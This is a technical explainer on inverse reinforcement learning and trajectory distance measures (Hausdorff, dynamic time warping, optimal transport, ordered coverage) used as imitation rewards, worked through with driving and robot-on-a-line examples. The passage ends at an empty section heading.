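# Inferring reward functions from demonstrations and evaluating them by the behaviour they induce

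## Reward functions, demonstrations and the problem of inferring one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the function is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. Although both could drive, they did not believe they could state the exact weights. Showing someone how to drive is easier, and IRL starts from such demonstrations. Economists study the same inference as dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust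 (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently arrived at much the same equations.

### A driver's routes as a decision process

Suppose a driver can get to work by the motorway, which takes 20 minutes with no turns, or by back streets, which take 10 minutes with three turns. Over ten mornings, the driver takes the motorway eight times.

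The usual model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (here the stretches of road), actions (the choices at the end of each stretch), the dynamics, which give the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ of at most 1, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

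return(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return. The demonstrations in this case are the ten observed trips.

A policy also has an occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

If the driver's home street is the first state, the chosen route is the second, and γ is 0.9, the home street has a total occupancy of 1, the motorway 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the back streets 0.18. The expected return of a policy is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on an older result that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing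 ρ(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s recovers the only policy that could have produced ρ.

### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inference problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Given an MDP without its reward function and the observed behaviour of an agent that acts optimally in it, the task is to find a reward function that the agent could have been optimising. They treated two cases in which the observer knows the whole policy, and a more realistic one in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

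For a finite set of states with a reward R attached to each, the solutions have an exact description. Write a₁ for the action that the policy chooses in each state, P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and V for the list of expected returns from each state under the policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives the condition from the definition of optimality: P_a₁V ≥ P_aV for every other action a. In each state, that is, the chosen action must lead on average to places at least as valuable as any alternative would. Since V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, this amounts to a set of linear inequalities in R:

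(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every a

A reward function R that is zero everywhere is consistent with any set of demonstrations. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy, including the demonstrator's, is optimal.

Ng and Russell regarded this degeneracy as a key issue in every case they treated. Their heuristic was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies, which a linear program can find. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, still describes inferring rewards from demonstrations as inherently ill-posed. One line of recent work, including *Offline Inverse RL* by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, estimates the whole set of rewards that fit and postpones the choice among them.

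### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng went round the difficulty. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), with only the weights w unknown. The feature expectations of a policy are then the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy is simply w · μ(π). Now compare a candidate policy π with the demonstrator, whose feature expectations are μ_E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

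| w · μ(π) − w · μ_E | ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

The candidate's return differs from the demonstrator's by at most the length of the weight vector times the gap in their feature expectations. If that gap is at most ε, the returns are within ε of each other for every weight vector of length at most 1.

In the commuting driver example, the features are time, in units of ten minutes, and the number of turns, with no discounting. The motorway has features (2, 0) and the back streets (1, 3), so a driver who takes the motorway eight times in ten has feature expectations (1.8, 0.6). An imitator who takes it seven times in ten has (1.7, 0.9), at a distance of about 0.32. If the driver dislikes both features equally, with weights (−0.5, −0.5), the bound on the loss is 0.22 and the actual loss is 0.10.

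Abbeel and Ng find a matching policy by alternating between two steps. The first step finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. The second computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The procedure stops when the margin falls below ε, and a mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. They prove that the number of iterations grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of features.

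Abbeel and Ng tried the method on a simulated highway, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. Judged by eye, the resulting policies reproduced all five styles, and most of the weights made sense. A style that avoided other cars produced a collision weight of −0.077, and a style that aimed at them produced +0.234. In the fifth style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. The policy did the same, but its reward contained a small positive weight on collisions. Abbeel and Ng had warned of this, since their guarantee covers the policy's return but not the weights.

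### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Matching features leaves something undecided, since many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistics. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that have the right feature expectations, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits itself to least beyond the data. Solving this constrained problem produces one multiplier for each feature, and the multipliers act as reward weights θ. Writing f(τ) for the feature totals along a trajectory, the solution is

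P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_τ exp(θ · f(τ))

Since θ · f(τ) is the return, this describes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, one who chooses trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of their return. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and those with lower returns are less likely but still possible, so an occasional mistake in the demonstrations does not rule out a reward function.

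Fitting θ is now a matter of maximum likelihood. With m demonstrations whose average feature totals are f̃, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ log P(τᵢ | θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The gradient of the first term is f̃. For the second, differentiate the logarithm and then the sum inside it:

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) Σ_τ f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) = Σ_τ P(τ | θ) f(τ)

This is the model's own feature expectation, so

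∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_τ P(τ | θ) f(τ)

The gradient is the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the model's. Each step raises the weight of every feature whose expectation is higher for the demonstrator than for the model, and gradient ascent stops when the expectations match. Abbeel and Ng's bound then applies with a gap of zero.

For the driver's ten trips, the calculation starts from θ = (0, 0). Both routes have probability one half, the model's feature expectations are (1.5, 1.5), and the gradient is (0.3, −0.9). Repeated gradient steps end near θ = (0.14, −0.42). The motorway then has a return of 0.28 and the back streets −1.11, a difference of 1.39. Since e^1.39 is about 4, the model takes the motorway four times as often as the back streets, exactly as the driver did. The fit is perfect, but the reward is odd because it increases with every extra minute on the road.

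A real city has too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the model's feature expectations recursively, working backwards from the destination to get the action probabilities and then forwards to get the visit frequencies. They applied this to Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and GPS records of 25 taxi drivers covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. This comparison tests how well the model predicts routes, but doesn't establish whether the learned weights were what the drivers cared about. IRL has since been applied at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and trained on 110 million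 trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the exponential-of-return form is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. Their counterexample has a safe road to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Extending the formula to this case by multiplying in the transition probabilities treats reaching the goal by the shortcut as something the agent can choose for a small penalty of log 2, so the model can favour the shortcut. The fix is to apply the entropy principle only to the choice of action at each step, not to the environment's randomness. The gradient still has the form of a demonstrator term minus a model term.

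### A classifier as the reward

Each gradient step needs the model's feature expectations, and computing them in a large environment means solving a planning problem every time. The adversarial version instead trains two networks together, a policy and a classifier. In Ho and Ermon's method, the classifier D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state and action came from the policy and not from the demonstrator. The policy receives −log D(s, a) as its reward, which is highest for moves the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. The two networks are updated in turn until the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's moves from the demonstrator's. At that point the best classifier outputs one half everywhere and the reward is the same constant for every move, which is why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count the method as IRL in the full sense.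 *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds a reward function into the classifier so that it can be kept after training. There D is the probability that the move is the demonstrator's and equals exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)). The policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Gleave and Toyer show that if training succeeds, f becomes the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. Getting closer to the true reward requires further restrictions, such as making the learned reward depend only on the state.

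### Copying the behaviour and recovering the reward

These methods serve two aims that are easily confused: imitation, which means learning a policy that behaves as the demonstrator does, and reward recovery, which means finding the function that the demonstrator was optimising. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat both as ways of matching distributions of behaviour, and separate them by whether they produce a learned reward. Someone who wants only the behaviour does not need to recover the reward first, and Ho and Ermon designed their method to learn a policy without doing so. On nine simulated control tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance.

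The reason to infer a reward rather than copy a policy is that the reward should still apply when circumstances change. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a slight change in the dynamics can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still describes the task and an agent can optimise it afresh. But this holds only if the inferred reward is close to the true one, and demonstrations from a single environment cannot guarantee that. Even a fully known policy leaves one number per state undetermined, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one and the rewards need not. Rawat and Rust illustrate the problem by using log π(a | s) itself as the reward, which reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly in any environment and for any demonstrator. This reward equals the true reward plus a correction that depends on where each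 action led in the original environment, so when the dynamics change, it no longer produces the same behaviour as the true reward.

The commuting driver is in the same position. The weights (0.14, −0.42) explain the ten trips exactly, and so do the weights (−1, −0.80), under which the driver dislikes both minutes and turns. If a new road opens that has no turns and takes 10 minutes, and the driver chooses between it and the motorway, the driver takes the motorway 53% of the time under the first set of weights but only 27% under the second. A few mornings with the new road would therefore help to distinguish the two sets, whereas another thousand mornings on the old roads would not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general result of this kind for maximum-entropy demonstrators. They show that the reward can be narrowed down by observing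 behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors.

In practice, an observer can rarely choose the environments and must select a reward using the available demonstrations. Each method above did this by choosing a measure of similarity between behaviours, based on feature totals, likelihood or a classifier's output. This leaves open how the choice of measure affects the learned reward, how anyone can check that reward when the true one is usually unknown, and whether an agent that optimises it does what the demonstrator intended.

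## Measuring the distance between two trajectories

Abbeel and Ng compared behaviours through their feature totals, and Ziebart and colleagues through the probabilities that a model assigns to trajectories. A more direct approach is to calculate the distance between one demonstration and one new run. Researchers use such distances to group similar routes, work out whom a person was copying, and reward an agent for staying close to a demonstration. There are many distances to choose from, and the choice can completely change which runs count as close.

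Suppose a robot moves along a line, and its demonstration lasts five time steps, or frames. It visits positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, so it reaches position 3 and stays there. Compare three other runs:

- a late copy (0, 0, 1, 2, 3), which waits for one frame and then follows the same path
- a stalled run (0, 1, 2, 2, 2), which starts perfectly but never reaches 3
- a reversed run (3, 3, 2, 1, 0), which visits the same positions in the opposite order

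The demonstration is a sequence of states x₁, …, xₙ, the other run is y₁, …, yₘ, and d(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the distance between two single states. On the line, this distance is |xᵢ − yⱼ|. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, separate such a comparison into a table of distances between every state of one trajectory and every state of the other, and a rule for matching states, which determines which entries of the table count. The four measures below use the same table but different matching rules.

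### Step-by-step distance

The simplest rule compares the two trajectories at the same moment and adds up the distances:

D(x, y) = Σₜ d(xₜ, yₜ)

- Late copy: 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3
- Stalled run: 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2
- Reversed run: 3 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 10

This only works for trajectories of equal length, and it counts every difference in timing as a difference in place. The late copy does everything the demonstration does and ends at position 3, yet it scores worse than the run that never reaches that position. Besse, Guillouet and colleagues (2015) raise the same objection for vehicles in *Review and Perspective for Distance Based Trajectory Clustering*. Two cars that drive the same road at different speeds are in different places at any moment, so comparing their positions moment by moment makes little sense.

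The measure can still be good enough when the alternatives are far apart. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, had people move through a grid collecting coloured gems after watching two simulated agents do so. The researchers judged which agent a participant had imitated by converting the average step-by-step distance to each agent into a similarity, exp(−average distance). On the line, this similarity would be 0.55 for the late copy, 0.67 for the stalled run and 0.14 for the reversed run. In the levels that hid the gems' locations, 63 of 72 participants were closer to the agent whose reward function matched their own.

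### Hausdorff distance

The Hausdorff distance drops timing altogether and compares the two sets of places:

H(x, y) = max { maxᵢ minⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ), maxⱼ minᵢ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) }

One way to measure the distance is to find the gap between each state in the demonstration and the nearest state in the run, then between each state in the run and the nearest state in the demonstration. The distance is the largest of all these gaps. The late copy and the reversed run both visit 0, 1, 2 and 3, as the demonstration does, so their distance is zero. The stalled run never visits 3 and gets no nearer than 2, so its distance is 1.

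Measuring in both directions is important. Every position in the stalled run lies on the demonstrated path, so the gaps from the run to the demonstration are all zero, and only the gaps from the demonstration to the run show that part of the path is missing. One of the rules that Dong and colleagues test uses only the first direction, comparing each state of the run with the closest state anywhere in the demonstration. That rule gives a distance of zero for the stalled run and also for a robot that never leaves position 0.

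The Hausdorff distance ignores order, timing and the number of visits to each place. It depends only on the largest gap, so a single stray frame can determine its value.

### Dynamic time warping

The Fréchet distance is one measure that takes order into account. Besse and colleagues explain it with a person and a dog who walk along the two trajectories. Each can speed up or slow down, but neither can turn back, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. It is 0 for the late copy and 1 for the stalled run. It is 3 for the reversed run because the dog starts at position 3 and its owner at 0.

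Dynamic time warping (DTW) keeps the rule against turning back but adds up the distances between paired frames instead of reporting the largest, so *Computing Similarity between a Pair of Trajectories* (2013) also calls it the average Fréchet distance. It comes from speech recognition, where two people say the same word at different speeds. In *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, Sakoe and Chiba (1978) require a matching to start by pairing the two first frames, end by pairing the two last frames, and advance at each move by one frame in the demonstration, in the run, or in both. DTW takes the matching with the smallest total distance.

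The number of possible matchings grows very quickly with length, but a recursion finds the best one without listing them. Let g(i, j) be the lowest cost of matching the first i frames of the demonstration with the first j frames of the run. The last pair must have been reached from one of three neighbouring pairs, so

g(1, 1) = d(x₁, y₁)

g(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min { g(i−1, j), g(i, j−1), g(i−1, j−1) }

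DTW(x, y) = g(n, m)

where neighbours outside the table count as infinite. For the stalled run, the recursion gives these values, with the demonstration down the side and the run along the top:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The distance is the bottom right entry, 2, because both of the demonstration's frames at position 3 must be paired, and the closest frame available is at position 2.

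The late copy has a distance of 0 from the demonstration. The demonstration's first frame pairs with both of the run's frames at 0, the frames at 1 pair with each other, as do the frames at 2, and the run's last frame pairs with both of the demonstration's frames at 3. The reversed run has a distance of 10. Its matching has to start by pairing 0 with 3 and end by pairing 3 with 0. Those two pairs contribute 6, and the smallest possible total for the pairs between them is 4.

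DTW therefore ignores speed and pauses but respects order. *Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Similarity Measures* (2023), a survey, describes it as the most commonly used measure of trajectory similarity, even though it is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. On the line, the demonstration 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 is at distance 0 from 0, 1, 2, 3, which is at distance 1 from 0, 1, 2, 2, but the distance from the first to the last is 2. Repeating a frame adds nothing to the distance when the other trajectory has an identical frame, but increases it otherwise. The longer a demonstration stays at its goal, the greater its distance from a trajectory that never reaches the goal.

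Sakoe and Chiba also limited how far apart in time two paired frames could be. If the limit is zero frames, DTW becomes the step-by-step distance. On the line, a limit of one frame is enough to give the late copy a distance of zero.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport treats each trajectory as a collection of states with no order. Every frame of the demonstration holds an equal share of mass, 1/n, and every frame of the run has room for 1/m. The task is to move the mass from one to the other as cheaply as possible. A coupling matrix Γ records the plan, with Γᵢⱼ as the mass that goes from frame i of the demonstration to frame j of the run:

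OT(x, y) = min over Γ of Σᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

subject to Γᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ = 1/n for every i, and Σᵢ Γᵢⱼ = 1/m for every j

The row sums ensure that all the mass leaves the demonstration, and the column sums ensure that it fills the run exactly. For the reversed run, this coupling is optimal:

| | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
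| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No mass moves, so the distance is 0. The stalled run has no frame at position 3, where the demonstration has two-fifths of its mass. Moving that mass one unit to position 2 gives a distance of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The late copy has two frames at 0 and one at 3, while the demonstration has one at 0 and two at 3. One-fifth of the mass must therefore move three units, which gives a distance of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

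When two trajectories have equal length, optimal transport can pair each frame with the frame at the same moment, so the optimal transport distance never exceeds the average step-by-step distance. The two distances are equal for the late copy (3/5) and the stalled run (2/5). For the reversed run, the average step-by-step distance is 2, but the optimal transport distance is 0 because the beginning of one trajectory can be paired with the end of the other.

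*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) calls this view of a trajectory a "bag of states". The bag records how much time the robot spent in each place, which the Hausdorff distance ignores, but not the order of its visits. The late copy therefore ranks last, even though it is the only one of the three runs that does the whole task correctly. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example on a two-dimensional grid, where a run that visits the subgoals in reverse order matches the demonstration as well as a correct run does.

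Some variants restore some of the order. One that Dong and colleagues study forbids pairing frames that are too far apart in time. With a limit of one frame, the reversed run's cost rises from 0 to 2 while the other two costs stay the same, so the ranking matches that of the step-by-step distance. Most programs also add a term that spreads the mass more evenly, to speed up the calculation. Zhu and colleagues point out that this term biases the result, so that even the distance from a trajectory to itself is generally not zero.

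The four measures give the following values:

| Measure | Late copy | Stalled run | Reversed run | Closest to farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 3 | 2 | 10 | stalled, late, reversed |
| Hausdorff | 0 | 1 | 0 | late and reversed tied, then stalled |
| DTW | 0 | 2 | 10 | late, stalled, reversed |
| Optimal transport | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | reversed, stalled, late |

The numbers in different rows are on different scales, but the rankings can be compared, and all four rankings differ. Each run comes last under at least one measure and comes first, or ties for first, under at least one other.

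### When stalling costs less than finishing

If the robot's job is to reach position 3 by way of 1 and 2, DTW gives the most sensible ranking in the table. But it does not always rank the run that finishes higher. For example, suppose the demonstration is the shorter 0, 1, 2, 3 and the robot can also move sideways. One run visits 0, 1, 2, 2, stalling at 2. Another reaches the end but stays half a unit to one side of the line at every frame.

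The stalled run matches the first three demonstrated positions exactly, and the demonstration's last frame pairs with a frame at position 2, for a total distance of 1. The sideways run is never closer than half a unit to any demonstrated position and needs at least four pairs, so its total distance is 4 × 0.5 = 2. By this measure, the run that stops early is half as far from the demonstration as the run that finishes slightly off the line.

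Longer trajectories widen the gap. A robot that stays at 2 for another hundred frames is still at a distance of 1, because every extra frame pairs with the demonstration's frame at 2 and adds nothing. With a demonstration of ten frames, a run that stalls one position short of the end is also at a distance of 1, and the sideways run is at 5. Huey and colleagues give a grid example in which a run stuck at the second subgoal does as well under DTW as a run that completes them all.

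Part of the trouble is that DTW adds up the gaps, as do two of the other measures. The step-by-step distance is also 1 for the stall and 2 for the sideways run, and the optimal transport distances are 0.25 and 0.5. The Hausdorff and Fréchet distances measure only the largest gap, so they are 1 for the stall and 0.5 for the sideways run. However, this means that one bad frame in a thousand would determine the distance for the whole run.

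Sakoe and Chiba knew that too much freedom to stretch time could make different spoken words harder to tell apart, because a short piece of one word could match a long vowel in another. They therefore limited how many moves in a row could advance along only one of the two recordings. A strict version of this rule requires a move along both recordings between any two such moves. Under that rule, the distance between the eight-frame run 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 1, 2, 3 rises from 1 to 5. But the distance for a run that waits and then completes the task, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, rises from 0 to 6, so the limit penalises a long wait even more than a long stall.

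### The distance between single states

All of these results depend on d, the distance between two single states. In the last example, d weighted sideways movement and movement along the line equally. If sideways movement has weight w instead, the sideways run has a DTW distance of 4 × 0.5w = 2w, and the stall's is still 1. When w is below one half, the sideways run, which finishes, has the smaller distance, so changing d reverses the ranking even though the matching rule is the same.

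With raw coordinates, the choice of units often sets such weights. If the line is marked in metres and sideways movement in centimetres, half a metre to the side counts as 50, and the distance for the sideways run comes to 200. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise putting all the coordinates on a common scale so that none dominates. They also recommend using knowledge of the task where possible. In a building, for example, the length of the shortest walkable path is a better guide than the straight-line distance, which can be tiny between rooms on opposite sides of a wall.

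The formula matters as well as the units. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues followed earlier work in using cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. This may be reasonable for a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, but it would be useless on the line, where positions 1, 2 and 3 all lie in the same direction from zero. The cosine distance between any two of them is 0, so stopping at 1 would look the same as reaching 3.

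Another option is to choose by hand which features matter and how much each should count. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, worked with a grid world in which a player rescues people from a burning building. They needed pairs of trajectories that were similar but received different rewards, and measured similarity with a modified Hausdorff distance. Their distance between two moments was a weighted sum of how far apart the player's positions were, whether the player took the same action, and how much the other objects in the building differed.

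When the demonstration is a video, each state is an image, and comparing pixels reveals little about the task. Researchers usually pass each image through a trained vision model and compare the resulting embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Huey and colleagues used a standard model, ResNet50, with cosine distance for simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm's broad movements seemed to affect these distances more than details such as whether the gripper lined up with the object. On a simulated humanoid, the distances from standard vision models were so noisy that training failed with every matching rule the team tried.

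For the humanoid, they trained a network on 9,038 images to predict the positions of its joints, and used the distance between predicted positions instead. This gave a smoother signal but introduced a new error. When the humanoid fell over, the images no longer resembled the training data, and the network predicted that it was still standing, so a fallen humanoid could appear close to an upright demonstration. They had to add a second network that estimated how familiar each image was and reduced the score for unfamiliar ones.

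Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, learned the distance from people's judgements. They showed a person three robot trajectories and asked which two were most similar. In one of their examples, the person picks two movements that look quite different but both stay close to the table and away from a laptop. The answers train an embedding φ of whole trajectories, with the distance

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

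If the person judged A and P to be similar and N to be the odd one out, the training loss is

max { d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0 }

The loss is zero once A is closer to P than to N by at least the margin α. Since φ takes in the whole trajectory, the method needs no separate matching rule. In simulation, the learned embedding matched the relevant features better than embeddings learned without such judgements, and it made people's preferences easier to learn. The benefit was much smaller in a study with real users. Some found the robot's movements hard to judge on screen, and others struggled to weigh one feature against another.

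### What each measure assumes about the task

The right measure for the robot on the line depends on its task. If it was moving in time with music, the late copy is wrong in three of its five frames, and the step-by-step distance is appropriate. If it was photographing a pipe, the direction of travel makes no difference, and the Hausdorff distance correctly gives the reversed run a 0. If it was spraying paint at a steady rate, the time spent at each position determines the thickness of the coat, and optimal transport can measure differences in that time. If it had to collect a part at each position in turn, order matters and pauses do not, so DTW is appropriate. If a run counts only when the robot reaches position 3, none of the four is reliable, which is why Huey and colleagues propose a measure of ordered coverage that checks whether a run has reached each demonstrated state in sequence.

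The demonstration 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 is consistent with all of these tasks, so choosing a measure and a state distance adds information about the goal that the demonstration does not contain.

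## Using distance to a demonstration as the reward

A distance between two trajectories is a single number for a whole run, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at every step. Researchers therefore split the distance into a share for each step and use the negative of that share as the reward. An ordinary learning algorithm then searches for a policy whose runs stay close to the demonstration. With this method, nobody has to write a reward function by hand, and one video can be enough as a demonstration.

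### From a distance to a reward for each step

Let e₁, …, e_N be the states in the demonstration. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states s₁, …, s_T.
2. Compute the distance d(sᵢ, eⱼ) between every recorded state and every demonstrated state.
3. Choose weights wᵢⱼ, which determine which demonstrated states each recorded state should be close to.
4. Give step i the reward r(sᵢ) = −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ d(sᵢ, eⱼ).
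5. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Dong and colleagues use this general formula to compare several published methods, which differ mainly in their weights. In the online setting, the agent collects new runs as it learns. In the offline setting, the dataset of old runs is fixed, so the researcher labels every step once and then trains on the labelled data.

Most programs also transform the rewards before training. For their offline tests, Dong and colleagues replaced each reward r with α exp(βr), which makes all the rewards positive, and then rescaled them. Earlier work had found that optimal transport rewards did clearly worse on every locomotion dataset with α = β = 1 than with α = β = 5. With several demonstrations, researchers usually compute a run's rewards against each one and keep the set with the highest total.

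### Four rules for the weights

With **optimal transport**, the weight wᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that the optimal transport plan moves between the two states. The rewards for a run then sum to the negative of its optimal transport distance from the demonstration. Zhu and colleagues describe how this became a standard way of labelling offline data, and *FOCUS* (2026) gives the same formula for imitating demonstrations without actions.

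Because the plan covers the whole run, the reward for a step depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a demonstration has two frames, at positions 0 and 3, and a robot starts at 1. If the robot moves to 3, the optimal plan pairs its starting position with 0, and the reward for the starting position is −0.5. If it moves to 0 instead, the optimal plan pairs the starting position with 3, and the reward for it is −1. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* that this can make learning unstable, since standard algorithms assume that the same action in the same state always gives the same reward.

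**TemporalOT**, Fu and colleagues' own method, adds a window to optimal transport. Step i can only be paired with demonstrated states from i − k to i + k, which prevents the plan from matching the start of the run with the end of the demonstration. The method also smooths each distance by averaging it over three consecutive pairs of frames. The window assumes that the agent moves at about the same speed as the demonstrator.

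They tested TemporalOT on nine tasks from Meta-world, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, with two demonstration videos per task. It succeeded in 61% of trials on average, compared with 36% for plain optimal transport. Training on the true reward, which was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, reached only 21%, because on most tasks the robot rarely achieved a first success to learn from. The distance to a demonstration gave the robot feedback it could use before its first success. But some robots copied only the arm's movement. In a task where the robot had to put a brown block in a hole, the arm made the demonstrated movement without picking up the block, which was close in colour to the table and hard for the vision model to detect.

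**Min-Dist.** All the weight goes to the nearest demonstrated state, wherever it comes in the demonstration:

r(sᵢ) = −minⱼ d(sᵢ, eⱼ)

Every state on the demonstrated path earns the maximum reward of 0, including the starting state.

**Seg-Match** divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the run has steps. The reward at step i is minus the distance from the run's state to the nearest state in segment i. If the run and the demonstration are equally long, each segment contains one state, and the rule becomes the step-by-step distance. If the run is longer, the rule compares its extra steps with the demonstration's last state.

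Dong and colleagues proposed Min-Dist and Seg-Match as simple alternatives to optimal transport. Neither has to solve a transport problem, which can be slow. With 20 demonstrations of a large maze task, optimal transport took 48 minutes to label the data, while training on it took 20 minutes.

### Rewarding ordered coverage

None of these rules directly checks whether the robot has completed each part of the task in order. Huey and colleagues designed ORCA (ordered coverage alignment) to do so. It first converts the distance between the robot's state at time t and demonstrated frame j into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the robot has reached that frame:

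P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(sₜ, eⱼ))

The temperature λ controls how quickly this falls with distance. C(t, j) is then the estimated probability that the robot has covered the first j frames in order by time t:

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t−1, j) and C(t, j−1) × P(t, j)

Either the robot had already covered those frames a moment ago, or it has covered the first j − 1 and is at frame j now. For the first frame, C(t, 1) is simply the highest value of P so far. The reward at time t is

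r(t) = C(t, N−1) P(t, N)

C(t, N) itself would keep rewarding the robot after it had reached the last frame and moved away. With P(t, N), the robot has to stay at the last frame to keep receiving the reward.

For the robot on the line, with demonstration frames 0, 1, 2, 3 and λ = 1, the late copy has a final-step reward of 1. The stalled run covers the first three frames perfectly but ends one unit short, so its reward is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The reversed run ends at 0, three units from the goal, which contributes a factor of e⁻³. It never visits 0, 1 and 2 in order, so its closest match covers all three from position 1, at a total distance of 2. This gives a reward of e⁻² × e⁻³ ≈ 0.007.

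Expanding the recursion shows how ORCA relates to dynamic time warping (DTW). C(t, j) equals exp(−λ × D), where D is the smallest total distance at which the first j demonstrated frames can be matched, in order, to frames in the run. Each of these demonstrated frames counts towards the total, but unmatched frames in the run do not, so waiting does not reduce the reward the robot eventually reaches.

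Since the distances still add up, many small errors can outweigh one large omission. The sideways run, which finishes half a unit off the line, has a final reward of e⁻² = 0.14, less than the 0.37 for the run that stalls one unit short. Changing λ cannot reverse this order. Huey and colleagues prove that covering a missed frame, or moving towards the next frame instead of stalling, increases the reward. But their proofs compare runs that are otherwise identical, so they do not rule out a higher reward for an accurate but incomplete run than for a complete but inaccurate one.

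### Training on mistimed demonstrations

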